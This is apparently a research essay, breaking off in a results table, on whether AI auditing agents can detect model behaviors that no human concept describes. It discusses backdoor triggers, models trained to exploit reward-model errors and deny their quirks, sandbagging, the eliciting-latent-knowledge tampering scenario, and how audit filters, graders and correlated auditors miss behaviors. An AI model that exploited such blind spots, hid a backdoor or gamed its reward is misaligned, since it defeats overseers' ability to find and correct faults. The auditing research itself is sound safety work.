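# Can AI Auditors Find Model Behaviors That No Human Concept Describes?

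## What an auditing agent does and where its vocabulary enters

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train the large ones to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, without specifying their behavior rule by rule. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A model may therefore do things its developer never intended, some of them only in rare circumstances.

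An alignment audit is a systematic search for such behavior. The auditor is the person or AI agent that searches, and the target model is the model under investigation. Audits by people take a lot of researchers' time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that the company, which develops the Claude models, built to take over part of the work. Such an agent writes a suspicion in English, tests it, and reports in English. Whether it would overlook a behavior for which people have no concept depends first on where words enter its work.

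### The audit loop

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) includes the complete instructions for one auditing agent, so readers can inspect each step. The agent's targets are copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers trained one behavior into each copy so that they could score auditors on finding it. They tell the agent that this planted behavior exists, but not what it is.

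The agent begins by chatting with the target and collecting oddities. It uses these to log a ranked shortlist of suspicions, for example that the target argues against laws on AI. To test a promising suspicion, it writes a few contrasting prompts, such as questions about an AI bill, a data privacy bill and a farm bill, plus something neutral. It compares the answers for their claims, caveats, tone and helpfulness. If the target criticizes only the AI bill, the agent records the candidate behavior with quotations, the control prompts that drew no criticism, and its remaining doubts. If the target criticizes every bill, the agent broadens the suspicion or drops it. Between rounds it may call tools, some of which show what is going on inside the target. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the researchers have it cut its candidates to ten, and another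 language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behavior.

A hypothesis-driven audit states a suspected behavior in words and then tests for it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion against evidence is easy, while producing the right suspicion from a large space of possibilities is hard. In one case, the planted behavior was hardcoding the answers to test cases. A tool showed the agent closely related material, on input formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Anthropic reported a related problem with its own investigator, which tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

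### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Tools that examine a target model's internals start from its activations. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list seldom represents a single thing, since it may rise for several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that can be present more or less strongly. They call a direction a feature if it corresponds to something the model distinguishes, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

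A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation x into another list z, typically a much longer one. A decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both so as to minimize the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most entries to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest entries. Each entry of z is a latent, which is zero on most inputs, and the decoder has one direction for each latent. The activation is then a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus the reconstruction error.

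Latents are attractive for auditing because nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. A probe, by contrast, is a classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen concept in the activations, so it can find only what they were already looking for, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. But latents come out of training with index numbers and no names. To label a latent, researchers show a language model some texts on which it is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer is a short description of what makes the latent active, which they can score by how well it predicts where the latent will be active. This labeling step reintroduces human vocabulary, and it can produce plausible labels even for directions that someone picked arbitrarily.

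### Four points where words enter

Wording shapes an auditing agent's search before it sends its first prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues define their agent's target as a reproducible pattern that would matter in deployment. They also list what is "definitely not the quirk": ordinary capability limits and refusals, human-like talk, responses to standard jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules), and garbled text or formatting artifacts. This list is reasonable when the researchers know what they planted, but in an audit of a model with unknown faults, it would rule out any fault that looks like incompetence or noise.

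The prompts, too, can cover only situations that a person or a model comes up with. Several tools in *AuditBench* use an auxiliary language model, which takes a hint in English and returns 20 or 100 test scenarios. The researchers tell this model that the planted behavior relates to general concerns about AI safety, and they suggest openings for the target to complete, such as "my real goal is to". The scenarios may vary widely, but they start from concerns that safety researchers already have.

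Tool output must be filtered before an agent can use it. A June 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reports that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which reflect only syntax or particular tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues run the target model on 50 prompts, take the 50 most active latents at each token, and have a language model discard those with labels about punctuation, single words or code syntax, or with no meaningful description. They instruct it to exclude latents when in doubt. A further pass scores how far the labels at each token share a theme and drops tokens that score below 0.4, on the reasoning that tokens with unrelated labels are probably noise.

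The researchers ask the filter to keep anything surprising, but it reads only labels, so a latent that nobody could label cannot stand out as surprising. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that proposes and tests explanations of features. That agent also picks its candidate features partly on semantic grounds.

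Finally, a grading rule determines what counts as a finding. In *AuditBench*, a language model compares the agent's candidates with a written description of the planted behavior and rejects anything vague. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) requires the auditor to describe the hidden behavior in one or two sentences. Rules like these stop auditors from scoring by hedging, but they also require every finding to be a short description in English. An auditor that correctly sorted a hundred prompts into two piles but could not describe the difference between them would score nothing.

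Graders can also act earlier in the process. In one *AuditBench* tool, an automated tester called Petri produces roughly 318 conversations per target. A judge model rates how concerning and how bizarre each one is, and the agent receives only the top 50.

### Behavior, trigger and internal cause

A full account of a fault covers the behavior (what the target does), the trigger (the condition in the input that sets it off), and the internal cause (the processing that connects the two). An auditor may be able to name any one of these but not the others.

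*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) measured how often the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code. The rate was 19 percent with no trigger words in the prompt and 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task. Both the behavior and the trigger can be described in ordinary words. CrowdStrike, a security company, lacked the information to determine the cause, but suggested that training for political conformity might have taught the model to associate such words with something negative. The company also acknowledged that political triggers were somewhat easy to anticipate. Its researchers tested 121 combinations of context and place from a list they wrote themselves, and they would have missed any trigger that wasn't on it.

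Sometimes an auditor can see only a model's behavior, not its cause. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed errors of a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher grades to recipes that contain chocolate, so a user would see chocolate in an omelette. The model adds it because it does whatever it believes the reward model rewards. That cause can be stated clearly in English, but nothing about the omelette suggests it.

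In a backdoored model, the trigger is hidden. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's wrong guess. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so an auditor who works by prompting would have to guess the right string from about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. The auditor may still be able to reach the behavior without the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that trains the target model a little further on a small fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviors without any knowledge of the triggering context.

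An auditing agent can find both a behavior and its trigger without learning that one causes the other. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that read a target model's activations. The tools' output almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one drove the other.

### Four kinds of miss

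An auditor's concept vocabulary is the set of distinctions it can express with words or combinations of words. A behavior the auditor misses can relate to this vocabulary in four ways.

An *untested* miss involves a known concept that nobody thought to test. Examples are "Quartz ledger:" and any political trigger that CrowdStrike left off its list. Peng and colleagues allow for this case when they write of "unknown" concepts. A researcher may be very familiar with surprise and still not know beforehand that it predicts clicks on headlines.

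An *unnamed* miss involves a distinction that has no word but can be adequately described at length. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want researchers to coin new words for models' concepts. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but only in a long and cumbersome way, and they compare this to talking about houses without the word "house". In practice, an agent that writes shortlists of one-line suspicions is unlikely to try one that takes a paragraph.

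An *untaught* miss involves a distinction that people could learn, but only if someone taught it to them through examples and practice. The closest thing to a known case comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four of the world's top grandmasters played better after studying positions that illustrated those concepts.

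An *indescribable* miss involves a distinction that has no description short enough to use. Hewitt and colleagues offer a possible example in adversarial inputs, where changing one meaningless word drastically alters a model's response. They expect that people will remain unable to reason about such cases, though someone may yet find a compact account of them.

Only untaught and indescribable misses fall outside the concept vocabulary. An auditing agent could avoid untested and unnamed misses with more prompts, imagination or patience. A benchmark score does not distinguish these kinds of misses, because an agent that fails to report a behavior scores zero whatever the reason.

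### An invented example

Each token in a prompt has a numeric ID that the model uses but a person reading the prompt doesn't see. Suppose a target model writes correct code except when the IDs in the prompt add up to a multiple of 17, in which case it inserts a bug. If the sums are spread evenly, about 6 percent of prompts trigger the bug.

An auditor that sends 20 coding prompts has a 30 percent chance of never activating the trigger. With 100 prompts it almost certainly will, and it can identify the result as faulty code. But ordinary models write faulty code too. If the background rate were 19 percent, like DeepSeek-R1's, the trigger would raise the total only to about 24 percent. An agent following the *AuditBench* instructions might well attribute the faulty code to a capability limit and move on.

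Say it persists. One of the faulty prompts asks for a payment page for a shop in Lima. The agent changes Lima to Quito, the sum changes, and the fault vanishes. This looks like a clean discovery about Peru, until further prompts about Lima turn out to fail no more often than prompts about anywhere else. Suspicions about payments, shops or the user's tone go the same way, each with a promising contrast now and then and nothing behind it. The agent ends up reporting a wrong trigger, or reporting that the target sometimes writes faulty code, which the grader would reject as vague. (A developer deciding whether to release the model might still be glad to know it.)

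The auditor's best clue would come from running the same prompt repeatedly. Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses to each prompt. In this case, a prompt that contains the trigger would fail all 30 times, while most paraphrases would fail at the ordinary rate, so the trigger must depend on the exact wording rather than the meaning. An auditor that got this far could collect the token numbers of a few hundred prompts and write code to search them for a pattern, if it thought to try arithmetic. The *AuditBench* agent could not run that search, because the researchers forbid it to write code.

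Looking inside the model might not help much. If an SAE had latents that track the sum, the texts that activate them most would share no subject, and the labelling model would probably return something vague or wrong. A filter that drops token-level and unlabelled latents would then remove them. The internal cause could also be stranger than the trigger. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that learned to use a Fourier transform for modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic involved here. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

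Even so, the miss is an untested one, because "the token numbers add up to a multiple of 17" is a short sentence in familiar words. Other triggers for the same faulty code would produce the other kinds of miss.

| Kind of miss | Trigger for the faulty code | Inside the concept vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | The token numbers add up to a multiple of 17 | Yes |
| Unnamed | The user has settled on a design, privately doubts it, and asks for code in a way that betrays the doubt without stating it | Yes |
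| Untaught | A quality of the prompt that people can learn to recognize from hundreds of sorted examples, and that no definition in existing words conveys | No |
| Indescribable | Membership in a set of prompts that a function with millions of learned weights picks out, where no shorter rule gives the same answers | No |

The auditor can see and name the faulty code in every row, so a grader that checked only for the behavior would count all four as found.

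## Theoretical arguments about what descriptions can and cannot cover

### Two overlapping sets of concepts

An auditor with unlimited prompts and time would still miss whatever lies outside its concept vocabulary. Discussions of whether anything important lies there usually start from a diagram that Been Kim published in 2022 and that Hewitt and colleagues, including Kim, reproduce. It shows a circle of the concepts people have, H, partly overlapping a circle of the concepts machines have, M, so some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines. Hewitt and colleagues' example of a machine-only concept is whatever lay behind move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, AlphaGo won, and nobody has yet worked out what general pattern, if any, the program had recognized.

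Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even where human and machine concepts seem to overlap, they differ somewhat. In 2017 OpenAI found a single activation, known as the sentiment neuron, that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, something like "sentiment-M", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. An auditor with a familiar label faces a different hazard from one with no word at all, because the label may fit every example the auditor checks but not others.

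The difference between human and machine concepts is a premise of their paper, not a finding, and they answer several people who would reject it or shrug it off. One objection is that the problem will solve itself: models have come to share more and more of our concepts as they have grown, and the rest of the gap will close too. They reply that the gap narrowed only while machines were catching up with people. A machine that surpasses people must know something they don't, so from then on the gap should widen. It doesn't quite follow. A chess program can beat everyone alive by looking further ahead with the same notions of king safety and material that people use, so better play alone is no proof of new concepts. (The AlphaZero study did find some, and people could learn them.)

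Another objection is that existing words are enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, so their argument supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, though they add that new words are easier to combine. Others would skip concepts and map every circuit in the network. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the worm.

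### Counting descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) look for a mathematical reason to think that human descriptions cannot cover everything a model represents. M is the set of all distinctions that one particular model represents and uses. H is the subset of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, whereas in Kim's diagram H is not wholly inside M. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains what they call xeno-representations.

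The size of X depends on what counts as an adequate description. X may be nearly empty if a ten-page description is adequate, but it is enormous, mostly for uninteresting reasons, if the description must be a single word.

The argument treats a distinction as a set. Let Z be the set of all internal states the model could be in at some layer. Any yes-or-no property, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of Z for which it is true, and every subset of Z corresponds to such a property.

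A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet, whether it is written in English, equations or computer code. All such strings can be listed in order, first those with one symbol, then those with two, and so on. Every string then has a number, and mathematicians call such a collection countable. Descriptions can therefore pick out at most countably many subsets.

The subsets themselves cannot be numbered in this way if Z is infinite, as it is when activations are idealized as exact real numbers. Given any numbered list of subsets S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, we can choose a sequence of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on from Z, and form a new subset D from every zₙ that is not in Sₙ. D differs from each Sₙ in whether it contains zₙ, so D is not on the list. For any given language, some subsets of Z therefore have no finite description.

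Real networks store numbers at finite precision, so the strict result does not hold for them, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. N possible states have a finite number of subsets, 2^N, and one can describe any subset by listing every state and marking it yes or no. But a layer of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 states, so nobody could write out the list. Fewer than one subset in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full list, because there are far fewer short strings than subsets.

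The counting argument implies that almost every possible distinction is indescribable in practice, but the same is true of a pocket calculator. An eight-digit display can show 100 million different numbers, which form 2^100,000,000 subsets, nearly all of them without a usable description. This is not evidence that calculators have alien concepts, because the calculator does nothing with those subsets. Pierucci and colleagues concede the same point about language models. They say that most subsets are arbitrary divisions of the activation space, and that a representation has to track some regularity and take part in the computation. The counting argument shows only that indescribable distinctions are possible, and they leave it to experiment to determine whether a trained model has any.

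Their argument leaves out an upper limit on how long a description needs to be, which exists because a model is a finite description of what it computes. Llama 3.3 70B, the target in *AuditBench*, has about 70 billion weights, or roughly a trillion bits at 16 bits each. Anyone can specify a distinction that the model computes by providing the weights and saying where to read off the answer. That would be useless as an explanation, but it means that none of the distinctions the model computes are among the infinitely many that no finite string can describe. The description each one needs is somewhere between a one-line label of about a thousand bits and a file of about a trillion bits. Only measurement can settle where the important ones fall in that range.

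### Why searches turn up familiar concepts

If models have so much room for strange distinctions, it is odd that researchers keep finding ordinary ones such as refusal, sentiment and location. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe has shown no sign of other civilizations. They argue that researchers have mostly looked for things they could already name. This is true of probes and of directions for personality traits, which researchers find by describing the trait and writing contrasting prompts. Even when a method needs no labels at the start, researchers tend to credit it when someone can give its results readable names.

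A search biased towards human concepts would return the same list of familiar findings whether or not there was anything else to find. We therefore shouldn't assume the list is complete, but the bias is not evidence that unfamiliar behaviors exist. The bias is weaker in some methods than in others. With an SAE, for instance, researchers can count the latents they fail to label.

Pierucci and colleagues set three criteria for identifying a structure in a model that no human concept describes. First, researchers must be able to locate the same internal structure again across a defined set of contexts. Second, intervening on it must change the model's computation or behavior. Third, attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable answers even though the structure itself stays stable. The second criterion matters because an SAE latent can match a readable feature of the input and still have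 little effect on what the model does, as work they cite on formal languages shows. For the same reason, they want comparisons with random interventions of equal size and fresh data for testing whatever the first search found.

The third criterion is awkward because a bad description may only reflect a poor describer. In the invented example of the multiple of 17, latents that tracked the sum of the token numbers could meet all three criteria: they would turn up reliably, suppressing them would remove the bug, and a labelling model would keep failing to describe them, even though one short sentence describes them perfectly. Pierucci and colleagues note that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Passing the test therefore shows only that a structure has not been described so far.

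They offer no confirmed case. Their examples of possible xeno-representations are hypothetical, and they say the mildest one, a feature that makes distant tokens more likely to share a letter, can be described completely.

### Reasons to expect overlap

The most obvious reason to expect models to share our concepts is that they learn from our writing. A model that predicts human text well has to learn the categories people use, and developers then train it further on human instructions and ratings. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap for this reason, but add that the overlap may shrink where training rewards something other than human language. In one experiment they cite, agents that had learned to communicate in a human language drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for success at a task.

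The natural abstraction hypothesis would give a broader reason to expect machines to share human concepts, one that applies even to a machine that had never read any text. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) illustrates it with examples from physics. A gear contains an immense number of atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, collisions scramble the details of individual particles, leaving only the energy, the volume and the number of particles. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: that for most physical systems, a small summary captures whatever matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide range of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

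If all three claims hold, an auditor and its target should have similar concepts of trees, cars and people. In 2021 Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim, but said that the tools to test it were missing. Two years later *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the research program, gave formal proofs of several of the program's theoretical results, but criticized its progress and its relevance to alignment. The hypothesis also covers only part of an audit, because it concerns summaries of the outside world, whereas a fault may come from an accident of training. Such a fault might depend on the sum of a prompt's token numbers, which summarizes nothing that a human or machine would need to know about the world.

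Other evidence bears more directly on whether different models arrive at the same internal organization. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024, holds that as models improve, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger models have longer activation vectors, and some standard similarity scores rise with vector length even for unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers had usually reported the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to improve by chance as the number of pairs grows.

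To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. One score, linear CKA, compares the overall arrangement of all the items in two models. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 and removed the upward trend with model size.

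Another score measures how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. About 1 percent would overlap by chance. The correlation between this score and ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Better models are increasingly similar in which items are close together, but not in how far apart the items are.

That agreement is decent evidence against the idea that each model divides the world into its own private categories, but it has two gaps when applied to audits. The study compared models with each other and included no people, so two models could share a distinction that people lack. It also used ordinary captioned images, which provide little evidence about the rare prompts on which a hidden behavior might appear.

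### When the words exist but the mapping doesn't

The arguments so far concern concepts that a machine has and people don't, but an auditor can also fail in the reverse case. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and people choose the actions whose forecasts look good. Some of those actions might leave the diamond stolen and the camera tampered with, so that the picture still looks fine. The predictor must have worked out the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, and the task is to extract that information from it.

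Everything here is easy to say in English, including the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer such questions, using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator answers from the predictor's internal representation of what is happening. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers in the simple cases, because the person is right. Their answers differ only when the person has been fooled, which is when the answer matters.

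If the predictor is large enough, a preference for simplicity in training favors the wrong reporter, the simulator, over the translator. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so the translator is simpler as long as the dictionary is short. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, translating "in the room" only requires checking a range of positions. If it works with atoms or fields, the entry for "diamond" grows, with no obvious upper limit. The simulator stays the same size because the human reasoning it models doesn't change with the predictor.

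The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI and the person think in different basic categories. They worry mainly about messy mismatches, in which some of a model's thinking has no short explanation and may not consist of anything a person would recognize as an abstraction. They don't expect a tidy mismatch, in which people think in terms of solid objects and the machine in terms of atoms.

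"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no estimate of how likely this is, and its method doesn't need one. The method looks for training strategies that work in the worst case, so one coherent story of how a strategy could fail is enough to reject it, even if the story is improbable. The same problem arises in auditing when a tool is trained to describe a target's activations and checked only against descriptions that people can already verify. A fluent answer in familiar words could come from a reporter that describes what the target represents, or from one that describes only what a person would expect it to represent.

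### Estimating what an audit has missed

Perhaps an auditor need not know what it has missed, so long as it knows how much. Statisticians have a method for this, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which now bears the name Good-Turing. Imagine recording animals in a forest and asking how likely it is that the next one will belong to a new species. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, who apply the method to machine learning, give the estimate as

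unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. The reasoning is easy to check. Remove any one observation from the record and ask whether it would have been new, given all the others. It would have been if its type appears only once. So f₁/n is the share of observations that would have come as a surprise.

Suppose an auditor records 400 episodes in which a target model misbehaves, sorts them into types, and finds 20 types that occur only once. The estimated chance that the next problem episode is of a type not yet on the list is then 20/400, or 5 percent.

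Now suppose that 10 percent of the target's problem episodes lie outside the auditor's concept vocabulary. The auditor reads these transcripts and sees nothing wrong. The 400 recorded episodes then come from about 444 real ones, and the 5 percent applies only to the kind the auditor can recognize. The true unseen share is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

or 14.5 percent, nearly three times the estimate. More testing makes the comparison worse. If further runs bring the estimate down to 1 percent, the true figure is still 10.9 percent, now almost eleven times as high. It can never fall below 10 percent, and nothing in the auditor's records hints at that floor.

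An auditor may also notice an episode but put it in the wrong category. If 10 of the 20 one-off types were really new, but the auditor put them under "sometimes writes faulty code", a type it had seen before, only 10 one-off types would remain. The estimate would drop to 2.5 percent, so the cruder categories would make the auditor more confident. Pal and colleagues point out that merging categories can only raise the count in each, so an estimate based on merged categories is a lower bound on what is missing. Using data from wearable motion sensors, they split 14 activities into 78 categories by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose, even though the recordings were the same.

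*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of estimate close to what a developer needs. Developers check results as they test and stop when they feel safe, rather than fixing the number of tests in advance, and this invalidates an ordinary statistical guarantee. The paper's procedure gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure. The bound holds, at a chosen confidence level, no matter when the developer decides to stop.

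The researchers tested the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model scored each session for success, and sessions scoring 70 or more were counted as free of failures. A second language model looked for specific failures in the remaining 1,033 sessions and described them, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. They then resampled from these sessions to compare the bound with the true value. The bound held throughout 3,000 draws in 97 percent of trials, against a target of 95 percent.

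The true value here means the value according to those labels. If an agent did something harmful in a session that the first model scored at 80, the session counts as a success, however many times it is drawn. Li and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on how the developer defines a failure and a new failure. They allow for an unreliable automatic labeler, but only if every true failure has some chance of a check that gives the correct answer. Otherwise the labeler could keep missing the same failures forever, and no bound would be possible. When the checker is a person, that condition amounts to assuming that people can recognize every failure when they see it.

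The assumption is reasonable for many failures. People can recognize that a model deleted a database even if no one could put the trigger into words, so the method can still count that failure. The assumption fails when the behavior itself looks harmless to everyone who reads the transcript.

### Comparing two auditors

A second auditor seems to offer an outside check. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs their inspectors have missed.

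Say one auditor finds 40 problem behaviors in a target model and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The first auditor found 24 of the second's 30, or 80 percent. If it found 80 percent of everything, its 40 finds imply a total of 50:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the two have found 46 different behaviors, so about four remain. With about 92 percent of the problems found, the audit looks nearly finished.

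Suppose, though, that the target has 20 more behaviors that neither auditor could recognize. The real total is then 70, and the audit has found 66 percent of them. The method described in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) uses three counts, which are the defects found only by the first inspector (16 here), only by the second (6), and by both (24). These counts stay the same however many behaviors there are that neither auditor can find.

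The estimate can be too low even when the auditors could find every behavior. Suppose there are 100 behaviors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Two auditors work independently, each with a 60 percent chance of finding each easy behavior and a 20 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each finds 30 easy behaviors and 10 hard ones, and 18 easy and 2 hard behaviors are found by both. The formula then gives 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. The same behaviors are easy for both auditors, which increases the overlap between their finds and so lowers the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) states the underlying assumption for software inspections, which is that many defects found by more than one inspector imply a low total.

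Better versions of the method allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find, in testers' skill, or in both (*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, 2018). These versions can reduce the error in the example with easy and hard behaviors if there are enough inspectors, which means at least four according to the 2014 study. They can't help with a behavior that no auditor has any chance of finding, because it leaves no trace in anyone's results.

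The formula can also put the total too high when auditors have different specialities. An auditor who looks for security flaws and one who looks for political bias, for example, will have few finds in common. Overestimating is the safer mistake for a developer, but AI auditors are more likely to lead to an underestimate. Two copies of one model share all their training, and even models from different companies have learned from much the same text. Ten such auditors might agree almost perfectly, and the formula would then give an estimate of hardly anything left to find.

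Replacing one of the AI auditors with a person, or with a method that doesn't depend on words, would make agreement between the auditors more informative. But measuring how many behaviors all the auditors miss requires knowing the total number of behaviors independently of what they find. Researchers who plant the behaviors know that total, but only for behaviors they could think of.

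## Audits of models with planted behaviors

Planting a behavior in a model is the surest way to know whether an auditor has missed it, and most measurements of auditing agents come from models with planted behaviors.

### The hidden-objective game

For a blind auditing game, Anthropic built the model that puts chocolate in omelettes. Its researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make them, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it had evidently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

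Four teams of researchers who knew none of this first explored the model freely. The organizers then showed each team one of the 52 behaviors and asked them to find its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

Three teams identified the planted behavior. The most efficient team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. That researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the SAE latents that activated, and found one that responds to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found that a plain search of the training data with the same sentence turned up the same text, because the sentence and the text were both about AI systems misbehaving. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the latents revealed the model's private knowledge.

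The SAE did better where the words didn't match, and succeeded in finding an internal cause that the behavior doesn't suggest. A search with the omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but some of the latents active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these latents on and off and confirmed that they were responsible for the chocolate in the recipe.

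The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The other three won by finding the few documents that had taught the model about reward-model errors and that list those errors in plain English. The game mostly measured how well people can find an explanation that someone has already written down, and Anthropic warns that real faults may not come with such documents.

### The same game with agents

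In July 2025 Anthropic reported that its AI investigator agent, which had tools for chat, interpretability and searching the training data, solved the game in 13 percent of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, which is easy to do with this target. An auditor who sees chocolate in a recipe may conclude that the model has a quirk involving chocolate, and every further recipe will seem to confirm it.

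Running many investigators in parallel, with an outer loop to combine their findings, raised the success rate to 42 percent. This is lower than one might expect from many independent attempts. If each run had an independent 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would succeed 75 percent of the time. Either the runs tended to fail together, or the loop sometimes failed to pick out a correct finding from the wrong ones. If the runs fail together, adding more will do little to improve coverage. The 42 percent figure may also somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test.

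Anthropic's evaluation agent has an easier job because a researcher tells it which behavior to look for. It then writes and runs a test of how often a model shows that behavior. In 88 percent of runs, the test correctly separated models with the behavior from those without it. The failures clustered in a few subtle or rare behaviors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* lists self-promotion, deliberately poor work on research tasks and hardcoded test answers. The two agents' tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that thinking of the behavior is harder than testing for it.

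A third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4, it also found that long conversations tended to drift into blissful spiritual talk, a behavior nobody had planted. People had no term for this, so Anthropic called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Agents can therefore sometimes alert people to a behavior that has no name yet, at least when it is conspicuous.

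### AuditBench, tool by tool

Results from one target model support only weak conclusions about agents. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 target models, four for each of 14 behaviors. The four differ in how they learned the behavior and in how the researchers trained them to deny having it. The behaviors include constant flattery, invented citations on AI safety and a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

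The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. With each tool, it makes 16 attempts at every target, or 896 in all. An attempt succeeds if any of the investigator's ten final guesses captures the planted behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes prompts and reads the answers | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | A helper model writes up to 100 openings of documents, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
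| Batch user sampling | The target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | The helper model writes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri with default seeds | The agent reads about 50 conversations that another auditor had with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the target's activations toward honest answers and shows the result beside the normal answer | 22.3% |

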